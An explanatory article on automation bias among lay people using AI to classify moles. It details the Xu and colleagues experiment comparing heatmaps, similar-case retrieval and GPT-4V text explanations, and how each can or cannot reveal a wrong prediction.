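# How the type of explanation affects lay people's deference to AI when classifying skin lesions

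## What is automation bias, and why does it matter when lay people judge a mole with AI?

A person notices a dark mole on their forearm and uploads a photograph of it to an AI program. The program classifies it as a nevus, the medical word for an ordinary mole, with 91% confidence. The person then has to decide whether to see a doctor. Staying at home does no harm if the program is right, but if the mole is a melanoma, a skin cancer that can look much like a nevus, the delay gives the cancer time to grow. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when a person follows the machine even though their own judgment, or the evidence in front of them, should have led them to a different decision.

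A program can also give a reason for its verdict, such as a coloured map of the parts of the picture that counted most, a few similar past photographs, or a paragraph by a language model. A reason might help the person notice that the verdict is wrong, but it might also make a wrong verdict easier to believe. The central experiment on this question, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 people who had no medical training.

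### Melanoma, nevi and the ABCDE rule

A mole, or nevus, is a cluster of pigment cells. Most adults have between 10 and 40, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*, and they are typically round, evenly coloured and narrower than a pencil eraser. Melanoma starts in the same kind of cell. It makes up only about 1% of skin cancers but causes more than 80% of skin cancer deaths, according to *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, a review by Caraviello, Nazzaro and colleagues (2025). A melanoma tends to spread sideways through the outer layer of the skin at first, and surgeons can usually cure it at that stage by cutting it out. Once a melanoma grows deeper, it can spread to other organs.

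Dysplastic nevi, or atypical moles, can be hard to tell from melanoma because they are often wide, mottled and irregular at the edge. They are benign and rarely turn into melanoma, and about one American in ten has at least one.

To help people pick out early melanomas, American dermatologists popularised a list of signs in the mid-1980s, the ABCD rule, which they meant for the public as much as for doctors, as *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* recounts. The E followed in 2004. Caraviello and colleagues give figures for each sign taken alone:

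| Sign | What to look for | Melanomas that show it (sensitivity) | Other lesions that lack it (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | One half differs in shape from the other | 57% | 72% |
| Border | A ragged, notched or blurred edge | 57% | 71% |
| Colour | Uneven shades of brown, black or tan, sometimes red, white or blue | 65% | 59% |
| Diameter | Usually more than 6 millimetres, or growing | 90% | 63% |
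| Evolution | Change over weeks or months | 84% | 90% |

Evolution, meaning change over time, separates melanomas from other lesions best, and a single photograph cannot show it. Diameter is also hard to judge from a photograph with nothing in it for scale. A person with a mole may therefore know something the photograph doesn't show, such as that the mole was smaller in the spring.

The rule's first four signs often miss nodular melanomas, which grow as a lump, and amelanotic melanomas, which lack pigment. Spadafora, Pampena and colleagues (2025) note in *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification* that the rule overstates the danger in people with many atypical moles. To settle the diagnosis, a doctor has to remove tissue and have it checked for cancer cells, because looking at the mole isn't enough.

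Even so, lay people can often spot suspicious lesions themselves. Patients or their relatives are the first to suspect between 41% and 57% of melanomas. In a trial by Spadafora and colleagues, 336 people who did not know the rule picked out 71% of the lesions that dermatologists had marked as suspicious. After reading a booklet, which a dermatologist explained to about half of them, they picked out 86%.

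Skin tone affects the risk of melanoma and where on the body it appears. Researchers commonly record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight, from type 1, which always burns and never tans, to type 6, which is deeply pigmented and hardly ever burns. Xu and colleagues count types 1 to 4 as light and types 5 and 6 as dark. In 2017–2018, the lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in the United States was 1 in 34 for White people and 1 in 1,000 for Black people. But people with dark skin tend to be diagnosed at a more advanced stage, and their melanomas typically appear under the nails, on the palms or on the soles.

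### What the program supplies, and how it can be wrong

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to assign a new picture to a category. For a mole, its output is a number, say 0.09 for melanoma and 0.91 for nevus. The designers choose a cut-off, often one half, and the user sees the resulting label with a confidence score, here 91%. That score can be read as "right 91 times in 100" only if someone has checked such scores against confirmed diagnoses, and even then it may mislead on a picture unlike those the classifier learned from. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) gave lay users a separate reliability score to address this. One case had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11.

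The program can miss a melanoma by calling it a nevus, or raise a false alarm by calling a nevus a melanoma. Lowering the cut-off for melanoma reduces misses but increases false alarms. A false alarm leads to worry, an appointment and perhaps a small operation, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

How often a user meets each kind of error depends on how rare melanoma is among the moles that people photograph. Suppose that 10 moles in 2,000 are melanomas and that the program labels 90% of the melanomas and 90% of the other moles correctly. It would flag 208 moles as melanoma, 9 of them correctly, and label 1,792 as nevi, one of them wrongly. A user with long experience of such a program would have good reason to discount its melanoma warnings and trust its nevus labels, even though the one missed melanoma is the most serious error.

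### Automation bias in the cockpit

Engineers had seen people both neglect automated aids and rely on them too much in aircraft and control rooms. In a 1997 survey of the research, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect *disuse* and the over-reliance *misuse*. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that designers make false alarms more likely when they set a threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They counted monitoring failures and biased decisions as forms of misuse.

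Automation bias is a form of misuse. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studied pilots, and her colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it, or an error of commission, in which a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An app that only raises alarms makes errors of omission likely, because people don't check again without an alarm. If a classifier labels every picture, errors of commission are the likelier risk, and these include doing nothing because the classifier wrongly labeled a lesion "nevus". That error may be the worst one, because *Artificial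 intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article about clinicians, reports that the effect seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. In a simulated flight task, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka gives the counts in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students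 without it. They obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

According to the published abstract, the unaided students monitored better, which is true of the events that the aid missed. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, lost about 2 on those it missed and, by subtraction, lost about 4 on those it got wrong. A good but fallible aid can therefore improve people's overall results while making them do worse on the cases where it fails.

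Experience did not protect professionals from automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka and her colleagues suspected that this bias arises because people save effort where they can, slacken and feel less responsible when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide this variety of causes, and so can steer organisations towards remedies, such as more training, that address only some of them.

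Medical researchers took up automation bias later than researchers in some other fields. For their review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers from several fields, with a focus on health care, and included 74. They concluded that most research shows decision aids improve overall performance, but that it often overlooks the new errors the aids introduce. Trust, workload, time pressure, task difficulty and the user's experience all influenced the bias.

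### Trust, reliance and the better judge

Skitka's students followed their aid's mistakes even though, by their own account, they did not trust it too much. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as one of several influences on misuse and disuse. Ventura and colleagues distinguish both trust and reliance from trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine. Someone may distrust a program but follow it because they have nothing better, or trust it and still go to the doctor, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of decisions.

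Relying on AI can be reasonable. Suppose a person working alone classifies 7 in 10 moles correctly and the program classifies 8 in 10 correctly. If the person follows the program every time, they improve to 8 in 10 but also make all of its mistakes. This is *deference*, which means following the answer whether or not it is correct. Whether deference is also bias depends on what other information the person had. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, whereas a lay user has a photograph and perhaps the ABCDE rule. When these give no hint of a mistake, it is reasonable to follow the more accurate program, even when its answer turns out to be wrong.

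To do better than the program, the person has to overrule it selectively. Let *p* be the share of the program's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that the person overrules and *w* the share of wrong answers that the person overrules. With only two possible labels, overruling a wrong answer always yields a right one, so the person's accuracy is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

This exceeds *p* only if *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When the program is right 8 times in 10, the person must overrule its wrong answers at more than four times the rate of its right ones. When it is right 95 times in 100, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high. Nobody can reach these ratios without some clue to which answers are wrong.

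### Can an explanation supply the clue?

Advocates of explainable AI hope that explanations will help users recognize when the AI is wrong. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* that systems should give users what they need "to understand, interpret, and challenge AI decisions". If a heatmap highlights a ruler beside the mole instead of the mole itself, the user has grounds to reject the AI's classification.

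Most such explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them to approximate the workings of a model that nobody can read directly. Hatherley and colleagues think these explanations can still be useful. They point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments, yet people still rely on them, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are false. They judge an explanation by whether it makes people more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, and they cite a study of radiologists in which heatmaps had this effect.

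Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) took the opposite view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, arguing that current methods are unlikely to deliver these benefits for decisions about individual patients and that rigorously testing the model is a more direct route to safety. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who is also last author on the experiment by Xu and colleagues, has said that people over-trust AI when they believe it can do something they cannot, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. Most lay users faced with a suspicious mole are in that position.

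Heatmaps contribute to the problem because they show where the model found something but not what it found, so the user has to work that out. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a map that marks the lower left of a lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the model used it, though it may have used something else.

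The two camps disagree more about whether users can tell a good explanation from a bad one than about whether explanations are faithful. If wrong verdicts come with visibly worse reasons, *w* rises and the user benefits. If the reasons are equally convincing either way, both *r* and *w* fall, and the user does better when the program is right and worse when it is wrong. The defence by Hatherley and colleagues concerns clinicians, who can compare a reason with what they know of the disease, whereas lay users have much less knowledge to compare it with.

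In an example from Xu and colleagues, the classifier mislabelled a dysplastic nevus as a melanoma, and the language model generated a supporting explanation that included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The National Cancer Institute uses the same words to describe asymmetry. But according to the table, about 28% of lesions that are not melanomas are also asymmetrical, and a reader who does not know that has little reason to doubt the label.

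## How was the main experiment with lay people run?

To test whether such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong label, Xu and colleagues had lay people classify moles from a single pool of photographs. Everyone got AI advice, but the accompanying explanation varied, as did when it appeared. The experiment ran online from 20 March to 1 May 2024. The preprint appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the article on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The article is now titled *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* because it also covers an experiment with physicians.

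The article's abstract, which Stanford lists on a profile page, gives the same number of participants as the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers wrote that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. They are more cautious in the article's abstract, writing that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. The main figures for right and wrong advice seem to have stayed the same through peer review, since Xu quoted the preprint's numbers to Columbia DBMI after publication.

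### Participants and tutorial

The researchers recruited adults through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They put attention checks in the middle of the questionnaire and dropped anyone who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than 5 minutes per image, which left 623 people. Few of them seem to have been 65 or older, because the estimated difference in accuracy between that group and the youngest adults has a margin of error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people aged 25 to 34.

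Before the task, participants read an introduction to melanoma and the ABCDE rule, answered two practice questions with feedback on each choice, and read instructions about the AI and its explanations. This left them better prepared than most people who photograph a mole at home. The tutorial may also have favoured the display with the language model's explanations. The researchers had told the model to follow the ABCDE rule, so participants who saw its explanations met terms they had just learned.

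### The photographs and the fixed error rate

Each participant classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. They could magnify a photograph by moving the cursor over it, but they received no information about the patient, such as age or sex.

The photographs came from a pool of 82, split evenly between melanomas and nevi and between lighter and darker skin. Melanoma was therefore far more common in the experiment than among the moles people normally photograph. The researchers drew the pool from 108,585 images of skin conditions, which they had assembled from 16 datasets. They chose only sharp images for which experts had labelled the skin tone and confirmed the diagnosis, for example by biopsy. Each of the 623 participants judged 12 images, so each photograph received about 91 judgments on average.

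For every participant, the AI was right on 10 images and wrong on 2. The researchers fixed this ratio by selecting images that the classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly, so the mistakes were ones it had actually made. The resulting accuracy of 83% was close to the classifier's performance in testing. Without a fixed ratio, the AI's accuracy would have varied between participants, which could have made the effect of the explanations harder to detect.

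### Eight groups and two decisions per image

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's label and confidence score. The other three explained the label with a GradCAM heatmap, three similar images from the training data, or a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of two orders, making eight groups of about 78 people.

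Everyone decided twice about each image and reported their confidence each time:

| Order | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human-First | Photograph alone | Photograph with the AI's advice |
| AI-First | Photograph with the AI's advice | Photograph again, with the advice hidden |

The second decision in the AI-First order is meant to make the comparison fair, since otherwise the Human-First participants would have had an extra chance to think. Human-First participants still had the advice on the screen when they gave their final answers, while AI-First participants had to remember it.

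Only the Human-First participants gave an unaided answer, so only they can show how the advice changed people's minds. The preprint's overall accuracy gain of 6.1 percentage points appears to come from them alone, because a separate analysis of the two orders shows the same gain for the Human-First groups and almost no change between rounds for the AI-First groups. If so, the before-and-after results for each display are based on about 78 people rather than 156.

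### The classifier

The classifier was a vision transformer, a neural network that splits an image into square patches and learns how they relate to one another. This version, ViT-B/32, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. It had already learned to recognise everyday objects from a large public collection of photographs, and the researchers trained it further on images of melanomas and nevi.

Xu and colleagues also wanted the classifier to work about equally well on light and dark skin. Medical classifiers can pick up a patient's age, sex or race from an image and use it as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, found that chest X-ray classifiers that encoded more of this information also tended to have more unequal error rates. Xu and colleagues followed that study's training procedure, comparing several methods and choosing one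 in which a second network learns to predict skin tone from the classifier's internal representation of the image, while the classifier learns representations that make this prediction fail.

One of the two measures the researchers report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how well the classifier's scores separate melanomas from nevi. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUROC of 0.930 means that the melanoma scores higher in 93% of random pairs of a melanoma and a nevus. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how many labels will be wrong at the cut-off the designers choose.

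Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. It is the average of sensitivity, the share of melanomas the classifier labels correctly, and specificity, the share of nevi it labels correctly. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one condition is more common. The full image collection contained 24,746 nevi and 8,686 melanomas, so a program that called every image a nevus would be right 74% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would miss every melanoma. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 85.0%, but this average doesn't show whether it was better at identifying melanomas or nevi. A classifier that correctly labeled 80% of melanomas and 90% of nevi would have the same score as one that correctly labeled 90% of melanomas and 80% of nevi.

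| | All images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.831 |

With ordinary training, overall balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 0.845, but the gap between skin tones was 9.1 percentage points instead of 2.1. The smaller gap might not carry over to photographs from other sources. When Yang and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers on data from new hospitals, the fairest on the original data were often not the fairest on the new data. In one of their X-ray tasks, classifiers with more equal error rates had less equal calibration. If the same happened with moles, a confidence score of 91% could correspond to a different chance of being correct on dark skin than on light skin.

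### What random assignment can establish

The experiment assigned participants to displays at random, so the groups should have been similar on average in eyesight, knowledge and attitude to AI. If people who read the language model's text follow wrong labels more often than people who see only the label, and the difference is too large to be chance, then the text caused it. The same reasoning applies to the order of the advice. Every group saw the AI's label, so comparing the displays isolates the effect of the explanation.

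The moles the AI got wrong were not a random sample. A classifier probably fails on unusual moles, which people may also find difficult, so low accuracy on these images is not enough to show that the advice misled anyone. The Human-First groups' first answers show how well they did on the same images without advice. However, no group looked at the images twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from changes people might have made on a second look anyway.

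### What two errors per person make hard to measure

Each group of about 78 people made roughly 780 final judgments on images where the AI was right, but only about 156 on images where it was wrong. If about half of the judgments were correct and all were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and 11 when it was wrong. The experiment therefore gives a less precise measure of how people respond to wrong advice, which matters most for safety.

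The groups are also a little small by the usual standard. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, put a typical effect in psychology at 0.4 standard deviations. A researcher comparing two separate groups needs 99 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

We can learn very little about a single participant from two AI errors, because their accuracy on those images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Xu and colleagues call people *deferential* if their final answers were wrong on both. But someone who ignored the AI and classified 7 in 10 moles correctly would still get both wrong 9% of the time. If the AI's errors fell on harder moles, which that person classified correctly only half the time, the figure would be 25%. Some participants labelled deferential may therefore have been unlucky or bad at the task.

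Two errors are also too few to show whether a person handles missed melanomas differently from false alarms, or becomes more careful after noticing a mistake.

### The mixed models

Twelve answers from one person are not twelve independent pieces of evidence, because someone with a good eye will do well on most of the images. Xu and colleagues analysed their data with linear mixed models, which can allow for this by giving each person their own starting level. In simplified form, the model for overall accuracy is

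accuracy = *a* + *b* × round + *c* × display + *d* × (round × display) + background + *u* + error.

Here *round* is 0 for the first decision and 1 for the second, and *display* is 0 for the label alone and 1 for an explanation such as the heatmap. The term *u* is how much better or worse a particular person is than average, *b* is the gain from advice with the label alone, and *c* is any difference between the groups before they saw advice. The most important term is *d*, the extra gain with the explanation. If accuracy rose by 5 points with the label alone and by 8 points with a heatmap, *d* would be 3 points.

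To compare right and wrong advice, the researchers used the change in each person's accuracy as the outcome and replaced the round variable with whether the AI was correct. In that model, *d* measures how much an explanation widens the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. The gap can widen because people gain more from right advice, lose more from wrong advice, or both, so a significant *d* does not prove that the explanation makes wrong advice more harmful.

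The background terms are age, gender, race, experience of skin disease and a score for attitudes to AI. Xu and colleagues call this score "human-AI collaboration experience", but it is based on participants' ratings of four statements about whether the AI is trustworthy, reliable, suspect or harmful. Participants gave these ratings after the task, when the display could already have affected how much they trusted the AI. Adjusting for the score could therefore remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

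Photographs vary, as people do, so a model should also give each image its own starting level if the conclusions are to apply to moles in general. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes the same argument about logic puzzles, because researchers want to know about all such puzzles and not only the ones they used. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they did this. Their margins of error suggest that they did not, at least when comparing displays under right and wrong advice. The margins are about 7.5 points for both, although there were five times as many judgments with right advice. This would happen if the researchers had first averaged each person's answers separately for right and wrong advice, which removes the individual images from the analysis. The stated margin would then probably be too narrow for wrong advice and too wide for right advice.

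The choice of images matters most for the AI's mistakes. If the pool had the same proportion of wrong labels as each participant's set, only about 14 of the 82 photographs carried a wrong label, and a few unusually deceptive ones could have shifted the results. Recruiting more people would not have solved this because, as Brysbaert and Stevens explain, the number of participants an experiment needs can rise without limit when it has too few stimuli.

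## How is each explanation made, and can it reveal a wrong prediction?

An explanation can help a user catch a mistake only if it looks different when the label is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the classifier chose its label first, and then GradCAM, the image-retrieval program or GPT-4V produced an explanation to support it. None of the three checked whether the label was right, though each could still have given a careful user a hint that it was wrong.

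### How GradCAM draws a heatmap

An image classifier turns a picture into a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. GradCAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, merges these grids into one heatmap for the chosen label:

1. For every cell of a feature map, the program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the label's score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
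2. It averages the gradients over the whole map, and this average becomes the map's weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
4. It sets any negative total to zero.

If *y* is the score for the chosen label, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *N* is the number of cells, then

*α*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

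heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The program then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the picture in colour.

Suppose a classifier has only two feature maps of four cells each and labels a mole "melanoma". The first map has a weight of 0.5, and the second has a weight of −0.2 because its pattern makes melanoma less likely.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
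|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Heatmap for melanoma | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Heatmap for nevus | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The bottom right cell counts against melanoma more strongly than the bottom left cell counts for it, but the melanoma heatmap leaves the bottom right cell blank. The last row assumes that the nevus score is the melanoma score with its sign reversed, so the weights become −0.5 and 0.2. A user who saw both heatmaps would learn that the right side of the mole counts against melanoma, but participants saw only the heatmap for the label that the classifier had chosen.

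Programmers also commonly rescale each heatmap so that its highest cell gets the strongest colour. The heatmap's strongest colour is therefore the same whether the predicted label scored slightly higher than the next label or much higher.

### Where the classifier looked, and how precisely

GradCAM was developed for an older type of network whose layers naturally form grids. Researchers adapted it to vision transformers by treating the image patches as the cells of a grid (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026). Xu and colleagues took their heatmaps from the last layer of a network that reads patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph has only 49 cells, seven across and seven down. A mole that fills half the width and half the height covers about 12 of them.

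A notch in the mole's border is much smaller than a cell, so the heatmap cannot single it out. The overlay's smooth colours hide this limit, but they come from stretching a grid of 49 numbers over the photograph, which adds no detail. A finer grid has the same problem. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the classifier's grid had 14 by 14 cells of 16 pixels each, and GradCAM could locate the hand but not the edges of the fingers. A vision transformer blurs location further because its layers pass information between patches, so by the last layer the numbers for one patch also depend on what the others contain.

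A heatmap also doesn't show which property of the marked region mattered. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, point out that some properties, such as a picture's overall brightness, have no location to mark. Their method ranks named concepts by their influence on a model. In tests with artificial images, it worked for six of eight pairs of concepts, such as square and circle, but failed for the two pairs that described position, which heatmaps show well.

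### Does the heatmap reflect the classifier?

A heatmap is *faithful* if it marks the regions that influence the classifier's output and no others. People cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, because colour over the mole seems sensible whether or not the classifier used the mole.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the heatmap again. If the picture barely changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Some popular methods failed. GradCAM did well on this kind of check in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper about a leaf disease classifier. Its sharp heatmaps became nearly uniform after the researchers randomised the network's last stages. But a heatmap that passes can still mark the wrong regions, because the check only tests whether it depends on the learned weights.

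Deletion is a harder test. Researchers remove the patches one after another, starting with those the heatmap marks most strongly, and record the classifier's confidence as they go. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence falls faster than it does when they remove patches in random order. Poolpol and colleagues ran this test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, using several ways of removing a patch. The figures are roughly the average confidence over the whole process, so lower is better:

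| How the researchers removed a patch | GradCAM order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Painting it black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| Painting it white | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Using the darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| Making the network ignore it | 0.336 | 0.512 |

GradCAM clearly beats random order in the last row but barely does in the first. Black squares are unlike anything in the network's training images, so they probably disrupt it wherever they are placed. Poolpol and colleagues consider making the network ignore the patch the soundest test, and on that test GradCAM was one of the two best of the seven explanation methods they compared. Their classifier is the most similar of these examples to the one in the mole experiment because both are vision transformers, but it labelled only 57% of the test scans correctly.

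GradCAM did much worse in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). On two networks of the older type, deleting pixels in the order GradCAM ranked them lowered confidence no faster than deleting them at random. GradCAM scored 0.486 against 0.498 for random deletion on one network, and 0.544 against 0.508 on the other. Because results differ this much between networks and tasks, a good score elsewhere doesn't show that the heatmaps lay people saw marked the pixels the mole classifier relied on. Showing that would require a deletion test on the mole classifier itself.

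### Faithful heatmaps and wrong labels

Even a faithful heatmap helps a user spot a wrong prediction only in some cases, most easily when it marks something irrelevant, such as a ruler or a hair. Janizek and colleagues recount how earlier researchers used heatmaps to discover that chest X-ray classifiers relied on markers that differed between hospitals. *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cino, Distante and colleagues, 2025) presents GradCAM as a way for doctors to understand why a program misclassified a skin lesion. But a developer who examines hundreds of heatmaps and knows which predictions were wrong has a much easier task than a person with one mole and no diagnosis.

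Heat outside the lesion is also an unreliable sign of a wrong prediction. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested GradCAM and two other kinds of heatmap on 1,345 mammograms that showed cancer. In 94 to 99% of them, removing the most strongly marked pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least marked ones, so the heatmaps at least partly reflected what the classifier used. Yet the hottest point of the GradCAM map fell on the cancer, or within 5 millimetres of it, in only 58% of the images of less dense breasts and 44% of those of dense breasts. Jaheen also filled in the lesions with surrounding tissue and found that the classifiers relied on the lesions less in dense breasts. Some of the heat outside the lesions therefore probably showed correctly that the classifier was using other parts of the image.

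A classifier can reach the right label using parts of the image outside the lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a collection of brain scans in which a program can predict the type of tumour from areas outside the tumour. A user who rejected every label whose heatmap highlighted such areas would overrule right answers as well as wrong ones. A neat heatmap can also misrepresent what the classifier used. In the sign language research, a variant of GradCAM highlighted tidy patches around the fingers, but when the researchers showed the classifier only those patches, its confidence fell by 97% on average. The broader GradCAM maps came closer to what the classifier used.

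Mistakes are hardest to spot when the classifier bases its prediction on the mole but still gets the label wrong. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier tended to perform poorly on lesions with atypical or unexpected features. If it labels a dysplastic nevus as melanoma because of the irregular edge, a faithful heatmap will cover the mole, just as it would for a real melanoma. The user sees that the classifier used the right part of the image and may therefore trust the label.

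### How the retrieval program finds similar cases

A classifier represents each image as a long list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Training pushes the embeddings of melanomas away from those of nevi so that the last step of the network can distinguish them. The classifier therefore treats images with similar embeddings as similar, even if they look different to a person.

Xu and colleagues measured similarity by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length:

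distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) would point the same way, so their distance would be 0. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and the distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be 1.

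For each mole, the program compared its embedding with those of the training images. It selected the two closest images with the same skin tone, light or dark, and the closest one with the other skin tone. Because of its skin tone, the third image would look different from the user's mole even when the lesions were alike. Close matches may also have been harder to find for dark skin. Experts had recorded skin tone for 18,265 images in the full collection, and only 13% of those showed dark skin. The researchers estimated skin tone in the other images from pixel colour.

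The preprint is inconsistent about whether the program also selected images by diagnosis, which affects whether the examples could reveal a wrong prediction. In the overview, Xu and colleagues describe the display as "similar images with the same label as the prediction", but in the detailed methods they mention only cosine distance and skin tone. The overview is explicit and the methods may omit a step, so participants probably saw only cases whose diagnosis matched the prediction. If so, a nevus that the classifier had mislabelled as a melanoma would appear beside three confirmed melanomas.

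Without such a filter, the diagnoses of the similar cases could have given a useful warning. Suppose that each similar case carries the predicted label 95% of the time when the prediction is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, and that the three cases are independent. These percentages are invented, but the classifier's accuracy of 10 in 12 comes from the experiment. A user who overrules the classifier whenever at least two cases carry a different label would overrule 21.6% of its wrong labels and only 0.7% of its right ones, raising accuracy from 83.3% to 86.3%. If the user overruled it whenever at least one case carried a different label, they would catch 66% of the wrong labels but also reject 14% of the right ones, and accuracy would fall to 82.4%.

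The benefit would shrink if nearly all of the nearest cases matched the classifier's label even when that label was wrong. This is a real possibility because the classifier derives its label from the same internal representation that the program uses to measure similarity. If the classifier places an unusual nevus deep among the melanomas in that representation, most of the nearest cases will be melanomas, with or without a filter.

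Even with the filter, the user can compare the pictures. If the three melanomas look nothing like the mole, the classifier may have matched them on something irrelevant, such as the lighting, or may not have found a good match. Participants could magnify the similar cases as well as the mole. But they had to decide which differences mattered, and a tutorial with two practice questions is little preparation for that.

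### What the researchers told GPT-4V to write

A different model, GPT-4V, wrote the text and had no part in choosing the label. For each photograph, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the image and the classifier's label, told it that the image "is diagnosed as" a melanoma or a nevus, and asked it to explain why to a lay person. They instructed it to follow the ABCDE rule, skip any sign without visual evidence, list only criteria it was certain of, and reply only with its reasons, in short bullet points. They also told it not to refuse and not to worry about ethical concerns.

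These instructions did not allow GPT-4V to answer that the mole looked more like a nevus, that the picture was unclear or that a doctor should examine it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the tone more confident. They generated each text once and did not select or edit the results. A newer and more capable model might judge the mole better, but the same instructions would still require it to argue for the classifier's label.

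GPT-4V received the classifier's label but not its confidence score, feature maps or embeddings. Any classifier that gave the same label would therefore have led to the same request, whether its confidence was 55% or 99%. GradCAM and the retrieval program use the classifier's own calculations, whereas GPT-4V wrote a new argument for the classifier's label. A deletion test on the classifier would not test that argument.

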